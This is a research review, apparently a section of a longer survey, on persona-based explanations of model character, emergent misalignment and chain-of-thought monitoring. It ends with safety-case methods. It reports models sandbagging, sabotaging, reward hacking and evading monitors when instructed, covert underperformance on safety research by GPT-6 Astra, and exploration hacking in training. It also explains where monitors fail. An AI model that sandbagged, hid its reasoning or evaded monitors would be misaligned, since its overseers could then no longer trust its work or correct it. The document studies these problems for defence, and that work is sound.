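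Minder and colleagues also tested selection, and found that the improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the character in the reflections. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model trained on reflections throughout still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model that had never read the reflections never cited them. The first model had therefore carried something over from pretraining into its behaviour as an assistant.

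They conclude that post-training controls which persona the assistant becomes but can't install values that pretraining didn't teach. The first claim fits their results well, but the second goes too far because their post-training consisted of 300,000 short conversations and no reinforcement learning. They leave open whether the link between the assistant and the pretrained character would survive reinforcement learning, and whether their findings hold for frontier models.

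### Narrow training that changes the whole character

The best-known evidence for selection is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in other areas too. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

The selection premise explains this as a change of character. Someone who puts security holes in other people's code without telling them is more likely than most programmers to be malicious, so training a model to do it makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The premise also explains why the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it on request is just following instructions.

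In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested it on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned behaviour. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly could rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

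Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining data, then compared its features before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten features had especially strong control over misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues note that this feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

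Training on insecure code made a model misaligned, and further training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. This is easier to explain if the training on insecure code had moved the Assistant towards an existing character than if it had built a new one.

Later work supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening individual features. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is evidence that human text supplies the misaligned persona, as well as that fine-tuning selects it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona subspace in the model's activations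 before any misaligned fine-tuning, so the subspace can't be just a by-product of that fine-tuning.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning might damage the model's ability to keep characters apart. To test this, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the answers its base model gives in the role of various other characters. If the Assistant still becomes harmful while the other characters remain distinct, a model can shift towards a harmful character without such damage.

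Some readers doubt that emergent misalignment is good evidence for the persona account. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless but well-meaning, so if the model had stayed friendly, supporters could have said it selected the persona of a careless programmer. Sam Marks replied that Betley's examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness, and that what matters is whether malicious behaviour becomes more common. He also pointed to an experiment in which a model trained to use outdated bird names began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks is more convincing about the bird names, but the commenter is right that successful predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence.

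Even if selection works as described, it may not select the character a developer wants. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that an aligned character and a deceptively misaligned one could behave identically throughout training, in which case alignment training could not correct the selection of the wrong one. A developer faces the same problem when trying to train a direct translator if a human simulator would earn the same reward. The selection premise therefore supports predictions about which traits occur together, but it doesn't show that the Assistant is sincere.

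### Experiments with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning could override the selected character by moving the Assistant to a different human-like character or by producing goals that belong to no human-like character.

Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model became broadly misaligned in several domains. It sometimes adopted a different persona, such as a "bad boy", in its chain of thought. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so they suspect that training drew on a representation of misalignment the model already had. This supports the supply and selection premises but counts against persistence, since reinforcement learning replaced the helpful character.

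Ordinary training can create similar pressure through reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Tice and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, as evidence that emergent misalignment can also occur in realistic post-training. Developers therefore can't assume that persistence fails only when someone deliberately rewards bad answers.

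Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's character. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix at OpenAI with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model scored higher than one trained on the standard mix in 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

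In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for general misalignment improved by 3.7 points, which could easily be chance.

These results fit the selection premise, because rewarding good behaviour in one domain improved it in others. But they don't show that the traits came from human text. Reinforcement learning might instead have created a general habit of caution, and the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

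### The argument that reward will displace the human character

The case against persistence begins with networks that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, starting from random weights and seeing no human games. Marks and colleagues accept that any goal-directed behaviour these networks have cannot come from a human character.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models may be different. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the model already has. Second, if a model can already simulate people pursuing goals, adapting that ability is a convenient way to meet the goals of post-training, so training will probably do that rather than create a new ability from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals.

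The evidence on the first reason is mixed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes work arguing that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards helps models reach good answers more efficiently but doesn't give them fundamentally new ways to reason. But Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.

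They also say their account is likely to weaken if post-training is scaled up massively, because a model would have more opportunities to learn goals that don't belong to any persona. Tasks unlike anything a person does, such as directly running machinery in hundreds of factories at once, might have the same effect. They hadn't found the account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression rather than a measurement.

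In the LessWrong discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo described a more gradual failure, taken from the scenario *AI 2027*. Developers first train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and this works. They then train it to complete long tasks, and its character changes. Its concept of honesty loosens until it no longer interferes with the tasks. The model also comes to pursue some goals, such as gathering resources, for their own sake, when at first it pursued them only to help people.

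Marks replied that he couldn't tell whether the model in this scenario was playing a worse character or had stopped relying on characters. Kokotajlo answered that it would be the same Assistant throughout, but the distinction between the Assistant and the model would break down as reinforcement learning made the model less like a text predictor. If he is right, developers who watch for a switch between characters may never see one.

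In *AI 2027*, this training starts to have a significant effect as it overtakes pretraining in computing power. Developers have already moved in that direction. Minder and colleagues cite reports that some developers use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that developers generate synthetic data on the scale of pretraining datasets. They also cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining roughly quadruples each year. At those rates, pretraining would use about 1,000 times as much computing power in five years, but there would be only 16% more web text.

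AI models have also begun to take over some of the supervision. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Astra is the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. These changes could all occur within the current paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it.

But computing power is only a rough guide to influence. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters. This is some evidence that most of the pretrained model survives, although changing a small share of the parameters could still change behaviour a lot.

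Synthetic text is also still linked to human text, because the models that write it learned from human text. Marks and colleagues suggest that text about earlier chatbots may gradually build a concept of an AI assistant that later models use. The supply premise might then hold in a weaker form, with character still coming from pretraining text but no longer closely resembling a person's.

### A deceptive model without a deceptive character

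Marks and colleagues describe a case in which every character remains human-like but the premises no longer help the deception probe. In this case, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics.

The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. In the second case, the system as a whole misleads the user, but Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never lies. A probe for lying characters might detect nothing.

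*are we aligning the model or just its mask* accounts for this uncertainty by making its conclusions about three alignment techniques depend on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains.

### Measurements that would show the premise weakening

Researchers could turn the selection premise into a claim that an experiment might refute. The figures here are invented:

> When people predict how a newly trained behaviour will generalise in this version of the model by asking what sort of character would show it, they are right in at least 16 of 20 cases.

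Supporters of the premise would write down their predictions before training each new version, which would answer the complaint that they explain results only after seeing them. If the predictions scored worse on later versions, that would suggest the premise was weakening. Supporters would also need to compare the scores with those of a simpler rule, such as predicting that behaviour outside the training domain never changes.

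Another measurement would use Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which are patterns of activity inside a model that control character traits. Researchers could find such patterns in the base model and check, after each round of reinforcement learning, whether they still predict and control the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant became more deceptive while none of the patterns changed, the cause would probably be something other than a pretrained character.

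Researchers could also count the features that exist only after post-training. In one earlier study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up less than 1% of the total. A sharp rise after more reinforcement learning would be a warning. A low count would be less reassuring, because current tools may find features that come from human text more easily and miss the new ones.

The Alice and Bob example suggests a test for the deception probe. A commenter on LessWrong proposed fitting a probe to cases where the Assistant lies, then trying it on a model that deceives by switching characters. If the probe failed, a developer could not rely on it to detect this kind of deception, even if every character in the model came from human text.

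Behavioural tests are less informative when models can recognise them. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment evaluations show about how the model generalises. A model might pass all 20 prediction tests by behaving as its testers expect, so researchers would also need the internal measurements. Reading the model's chain of thought could be another check, provided reinforcement learning hasn't moved that text too far from ordinary language.

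## The premise that written reasoning shows what the model is doing

Developers read a model's chain of thought to learn what the model is doing and why. Whether they can learn this depends on three separate premises:

- Faithfulness: the text states the real causes of the model's answer.
- Necessity: the model cannot do hard tasks without writing out its reasoning.
- Monitorability: a monitor that reads the text, and perhaps sees the model's actions too, can find what it is looking for.

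Monitoring can work even if the written reasoning is not completely faithful. Suppose a coding agent can't get a program to pass its tests, so it writes, "The test expects 42, so I'll return 42 for this input, which also keeps the code simple." If the agent took the shortcut because training had rewarded it for passing tests, the remark about simplicity gives a false motive. A monitor can still detect the cheating without knowing the true motive, because the text describes the cheat.

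Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, a monitor may not be able to tell from the text what the model is doing. A model that has to write out a long calculation may not have to write what the calculation is for. Text that accurately reflects the model's reasoning can also be useless to a monitor that can't follow its abbreviations.

The premises need different tests. Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, checking whether it changes the answer, and seeing whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought. They can test necessity by stopping the model from writing any reasoning and seeing which tasks it can still do. They can test monitorability by comparing a monitor's verdicts about what the model did with what it actually did.

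### How much a model can compute without writing

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify the main argument that chain of thought is necessary, which is that a transformer's fixed number of layers forces it to write during long calculations. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of sequential computation a model can perform without passing through readable text.

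To calculate it, they break the model's computation into simple operations that each take at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. Adding four numbers takes two steps, for example, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the totals. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

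The paper's worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them up and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output takes a multiplication and a sum, which is 1 + 2 = 3 steps. The network's depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

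Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of activations per token, *S* is the number of tokens the model is reading, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because most of the steps in a layer come from long sums.

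In a toy transformer with 4 layers, 256 activations per token and 1,024 input tokens, each layer contributes 4 × log₂ 256 + log₂ 1,024 + 17 = 4 × 8 + 10 + 17 = 59 steps. The whole model therefore has a depth of 4 × 59 = 236.

Writing a chain of thought hardly changes this figure, because the count restarts at every readable token. The table shows how some other changes affect the figure.

| Change to the toy transformer | Opaque serial depth |
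|---|---|
| None | 236 |
| Twice as many tokens to read | 240 |
| Twice as many activations per token | 252 |
| Twice as many layers | 472 |
| The same four layers, run three times for each token | 708 |
| 100 steps of reasoning in activations, with no readable text between them | 23,600 |

The figure of 708 is for a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times before producing the next one. Looping, also called recurrent depth, makes a model deeper without adding weights. Geiping and colleagues described a version of it in 2025.

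A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that 60 layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 layers run once. But the number of loops is much easier to change than the number of layers. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with an average of 32 loops and found that it could make use of 64. A claim about a looped model should therefore state the maximum number of loops it allows.

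Geiping and colleagues also proposed a variant in which layers at different depths share the stored results that attention reads. Information from the last loop on one token can then reach the first loop on the next, so an unreadable chain of computation can run through the whole text, and its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield and colleagues, who count operations slightly differently, found no open-source model with a readable chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000. They also report that depth has grown slowly in recent years.

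These figures depend on which parts of the computation count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and refines it over many steps, passing both draft tokens and vectors from each step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if what passes between steps is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable.

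Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases with a rule. Tokens count as readable if the model learned their meanings in pretraining from material people can understand. Developers also must not have added new symbols or vectors that lack such meanings, or altered the model so that its tokens carry another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, when the design is still easy to change.

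The drawback is that ordinary reinforcement learning never changes a model's measured depth, even if the model learns to write gibberish. Low opaque serial depth is evidence that a model has to write something down during a long calculation, but a developer needs other evidence that a monitor can understand what the model writes.

Depth also limits what a model can do without writing, but better training could let a model use the same number of layers more effectively and solve harder problems without writing. And we don't know how many sequential steps a harmful plan requires, so a developer can't pick a depth and conclude that any shallower model is safe.

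### Early tests of monitorability and control

When Korbak and colleagues recommended chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2025, they called it fragile. In December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests that would show whether it was becoming less reliable. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, divide them into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's environment, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
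- Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, such as a piece of mathematics that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests look for something researchers can check in the model's output, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to detect it.

Only the intervention tests come close to testing faithfulness. In the others, a monitor can succeed even if the text gives a false motive.

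The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and final outputs alone. Longer chains of thought were also generally easier to monitor. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports a related OpenAI finding that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that reasons briefly. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, so a company that answers millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the model that writes less.

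All these results could be misleading if a model can choose what its chain of thought reveals. In March 2026 OpenAI tested this with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as "write only in lowercase" or "avoid certain words". A model's controllability is the share of cases in which it follows the instruction.

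OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that models had little control over their reasoning, and that this control fell further as the reasoning got longer and as models received more post-training. Hiding a plan is much harder than following an instruction about lowercase letters, so models that couldn't follow the instruction seemed unlikely to be able to hide a plan. If more post-training reduced control, developers could also hope that monitoring would keep working after further training.

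### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

That hope faded in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability and a large rise in controllability.

OpenAI repeated the December tests on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arises because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. In three of the test environments, the gap largely disappears when both models' chains of thought are longer and equal in length.

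Comparing texts of equal length shows whether Astra's text is less informative than Sol's. But a developer who wants to know how well a monitor will work should compare the models at the same reasoning setting, because Astra's tendency to write less is part of the problem. At the medium setting, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. (The monitor in these tests was Sol itself, so some of the difference might come from Sol finding its own style easier to read.)

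Two environments still showed a gap at longer lengths. In one, which used health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared unrelated to the change. This is a clear failure of faithfulness. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did.

In the December tests, a monitor that saw only actions and final outputs scored higher on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes some of the improvement to flaws in the tests. In one environment, the score was higher for Astra because it hid a violation less skilfully. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse on Astra.

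The change in controllability was larger. Short texts are easier to control, so OpenAI compared texts of similar length. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, these were the results:

| Model | Controllability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra followed such instructions in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%, though Astra's shorter reasoning may explain part of the difference. AISI's figures are not comparable with OpenAI's. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had found the opposite with earlier models.

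Astra also depends less on written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Sol solves half of the competition mathematics problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, while Astra solves half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also do many more tasks without written reasoning, including some that allow no room for working in the answer.

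### When the model tries to avoid detection

Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave and avoid detection. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, was the hardest behaviour to catch. Sol and Astra both lowered their accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but less than 11% of Astra's.

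When OpenAI ran the first stage of its ordinary monitoring system on full records of the same questions, which contain more than the chain of thought, it still caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model made an honest mistake or chose to fail. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

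Sabotage was easier to catch because it requires actions. OpenAI gave the models a coding task and a secret instruction to sabotage a copy of the company's systems. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. It sometimes avoided triggering urgent alerts in the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which has to limit false alarms.

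In another test, OpenAI asked the models to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing a programming task. It chose problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions detected this every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide substantial reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may mostly involve tasks that need no chain of thought.

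The mathematics result only partly supports that suggestion. The monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, so any sign of the calculation was enough to catch the model. A harmful task might require written reasoning that looks innocent, such as notes on how a system works, while the decision to misuse the system is simple enough to make without writing it down. The length of reasoning a task requires therefore does not reliably predict how much of the incriminating part will appear in the text.

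In one case, a model misbehaved without being told to, and its written reasoning didn't explain the misbehaviour. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that Astra was adding needless requirements and abandoning working solutions on safety research. OpenAI tested this with matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work.

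In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Astra might have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them. Whether or not the underperformance was strategic, it weakens a claim that relies on written reasoning, because the researchers learned of it from the quality of Astra's work.

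### The dispute over the cause

Around the release, press reports suggested that Astra might use a looped transformer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* links a report by The Information to the fall in monitorability. It adds that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring fragile. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the same paper asked developers to report such changes.

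Pachocki answered that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that runs hundreds of loops before writing each token.

But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the fall in monitorability is relative to Sol. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4's depth was 10,000, Sol's was 7,000 and Astra's is 19,000. Pachocki's statement would be true, yet Astra would be 2.7 times as deep as Sol. Sheffield and colleagues think a twofold or threefold increase is possible. They say the cause of the fall is unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

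In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not particularly explain the change in *controllability*. This denial doesn't cover the rise in what Astra can do without a chain of thought, or the fall in monitorability as a whole. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, publicly made a broader claim. He attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and said that OpenAI did not think architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought was responsible.

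Direct training pressure on written reasoning could make it less reliable, because a model that loses reward for what it writes can learn to write something else. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind affected Astra. It accidentally graded the chains of thought of some earlier models during training and found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough pressure would reduce monitorability.

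In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published a study that separates two possible causes of lower monitorability. One is the ability to reason without a chain of thought, which corresponds to the necessity premise. The other is controllability. They found different influences on each:

| Influence | What it can increase |
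|---|---|
| A base model that predicts text more accurately | Reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes of architecture | Reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Training on data that models generated | Controllability |

This resolves the apparent conflict with the system card. OpenAI denied that architecture caused the rise in controllability, while the later study links architecture to a different ability, reasoning silently. Korbak's broader claim is harder to reconcile with the study, which he co-wrote, because some architectural changes can weaken one of the premises that monitoring relies on. His claim could still be right about Astra if its architectural changes had little effect.

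The two causes may also be less separate than they appear in the table. OpenAI observed that Astra's controllability rose together with its ability to work without a chain of thought. A model that relies less on its written reasoning may be freer to write whatever the instructions require. If so, an architectural change could increase controllability indirectly. Researchers could measure how much architecture contributed by training two models on the same data, one with the change and one without, and running both sets of tests on each.

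Pachocki and colleagues call the two measurements imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors. The study nevertheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Even if OpenAI removed every architectural change, better pretraining and more reinforcement learning would still tend to make them harder to monitor.

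### Which premises still hold

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, so good results may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. According to thezvi, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

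A model's written reasoning is not always faithful to what the model is doing. The health questions show that something can influence Astra's answer while its chain of thought gives other reasons. A safety claim about Astra shouldn't assume that the stated reasons are complete, though the chain of thought can still be useful evidence.

Models with low opaque serial depth still need written reasoning for long calculations. For Astra, the best evidence of this comes from mathematics problems that take it at least 1,000 tokens to solve. The premise has become much weaker for shorter tasks, and AISI's estimates suggest that the boundary between tasks that need written reasoning and tasks that don't moved a long way between Sol and Astra. The premise would probably fail for a model that carried out hundreds of steps of reasoning in its activations.

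Monitorability depends on both the model and the behaviour. For Sol, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought caught nearly all the sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions. The same method fails on Astra when its instructions tell it to avoid detection. For sabotage by Astra, the tests support a narrower premise:

> When GPT-6 Astra takes harmful actions in environments like the ones OpenAI tested, a sensitive monitor that sees the model's reasoning and actions almost always detects them.

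That monitor would raise more false alarms than the system OpenAI runs in practice, so a developer who relies on this premise must be able to investigate them. The developer would need to repeat the tests for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the newer model is better at avoiding some monitors.

Nothing comparable is available for sandbagging. A developer can't be sure from Astra's chain of thought that it did its best on a dangerous-capability test or on safety research. Other checks might help, such as comparing its results on tasks of similar difficulty that are described differently, which is how OpenAI measured the problem with safety research. OpenAI is also looking at monitors that read activations, but these would again raise the question of whether a probe fitted to one kind of deception works on another.

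## How safety cases and research papers record their assumptions

A premise about when monitors can detect sabotage is useful only if the people who rely on it can find it, see the evidence for it and notice when it stops being true. Developers can record such premises in a safety case. Researchers don't always list theirs, but when they do, they usually put them in a paper's assumptions or limitations section.

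### How a safety case holds an assumption

Many safety cases use a notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains. The writer starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this system will not cause unacceptable harm", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Arguments explain why the smaller claims, or the evidence, are enough to support the claim above them.

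When a safety case splits a claim into smaller claims that don't logically imply it, the writer adds a side-claim that the smaller claims cover everything important. Suppose a developer argues that an AI agent is safe because it can't fake research results, smuggle out malicious code or escape. The side-claim is that no other kind of harm matters. Such a side-claim is easy to overlook and needs its own evidence.

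Another common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions in its account of safety engineering. GSN's goals, strategies and solutions correspond roughly to claims, arguments and evidence. It also has three elements for recording what the writer takes for granted. Context gives the scope, a justification explains why the writer chose a particular step, and an assumption is a statement the writer deliberately leaves unsupported.

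Here is a small argument for the deception probe in GSN, with invented figures:

- Main goal: The probe misses no more than 2% of deceptive conversations.
- Context: One named version of the model, in English conversations of up to 20 turns, for the next six months.
- Strategy: Argue from the probe's results on test transcripts to its results in use.
- Justification: Confirmed deception in real conversations is too rare for anyone to measure the miss rate directly.
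- Assumption: Deception in use produces the same pattern of activations as deception in the test transcripts.
- Supporting goal: The probe misses no more than 2% of deceptive test transcripts.
- Solution: The probe caught all 150 deceptive transcripts in a test on new data.

Most of the doubt about this argument is about the assumption, the one statement the writer can leave without evidence under GSN. A reviewer could ask the writer to relabel it as another goal, which the writer would then have to support, perhaps by testing the probe on kinds of deception missing from its training data.

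A defeater for the same argument is that the probe may be responding to an instruction to lie, as Kumar's probes may have done. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes defeaters part of the safety case. The writer records each doubt beside the step it threatens and investigates it. The writer can then refute the doubt with evidence, change the argument, or accept the doubt as a remaining risk and explain why. Refuted doubts are worth keeping in the record because one of them may apply again to a new model, and reviewers can then see which evidence used to answer it.

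### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used the Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) format to sketch a safety case for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. They assume that the agent is slightly better than people at this work and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. Developers then reset the datacentre. They train the agent through debate and keep training it this way while it is in use.

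The safety case has four main claims, each with its own assumptions.

| Claim | Main assumptions | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in debates | Ordinary training can find such play in a reasonable time, and the agent doesn't hold back strategies that would earn high rewards | Structural |
| An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases | Debaters can't win with flaws that nobody can find, small errors don't change conclusions, and judges make few systematic mistakes | Partly structural, and partly about the questions and the judges |
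| The error rate stays low during use | Developers retrain the agent on its real work often enough to correct any drift | Mostly about deployment |
| The agent can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate | Serious harm takes many bad actions, and the agent can't coordinate them across runs | Mostly about deployment |

Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main threat to the first claim. An agent does this when it avoids trying some strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Its reward then stops rising, and training appears to have finished.

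The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, evidence that the agent isn't giving up substantial rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get one. One idea is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence it was already playing well. Buhl and colleagues prefer working on this problem to detecting scheming directly, because it doesn't require a definition of scheming.

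The second claim is difficult to establish because people can't check the agent's answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine a process called M that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each path. M would take far too much computation to run. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and separately that M's answers are true even after small changes.

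A theorem about debate could support the first of these steps but not the second. Some truths may be impossible to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. M could also accept a false conclusion if a debater used one term in two senses. Buhl and colleagues record both as defeaters. They also leave some evidence boxes empty. One is for stability, the assumption that small errors don't change conclusions. Another is for their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle, which they describe as "mostly a hunch".

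The fourth claim requires calculating how likely the agent is to take enough bad actions in one run to commit sabotage. As an invented example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, for an average of one per run, and sabotage requires ten. If the agent's errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million.

An agent that takes no bad actions in nine runs out of ten and ten in the other averages one per run, but sabotage would be possible in 10% of its runs. Buhl and colleagues recommend using probability distributions instead of a single error rate, and they list coordination between runs as a defeater. A developer would also need a premise about how errors cluster within a run, which is structural because it depends on why the agent makes errors.

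Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. But showing which claims still lack evidence is useful to other researchers. Someone who finds a way to detect exploration hacking, for example, can see which claim it would support and what would still be missing.

### A safety case built on written reasoning

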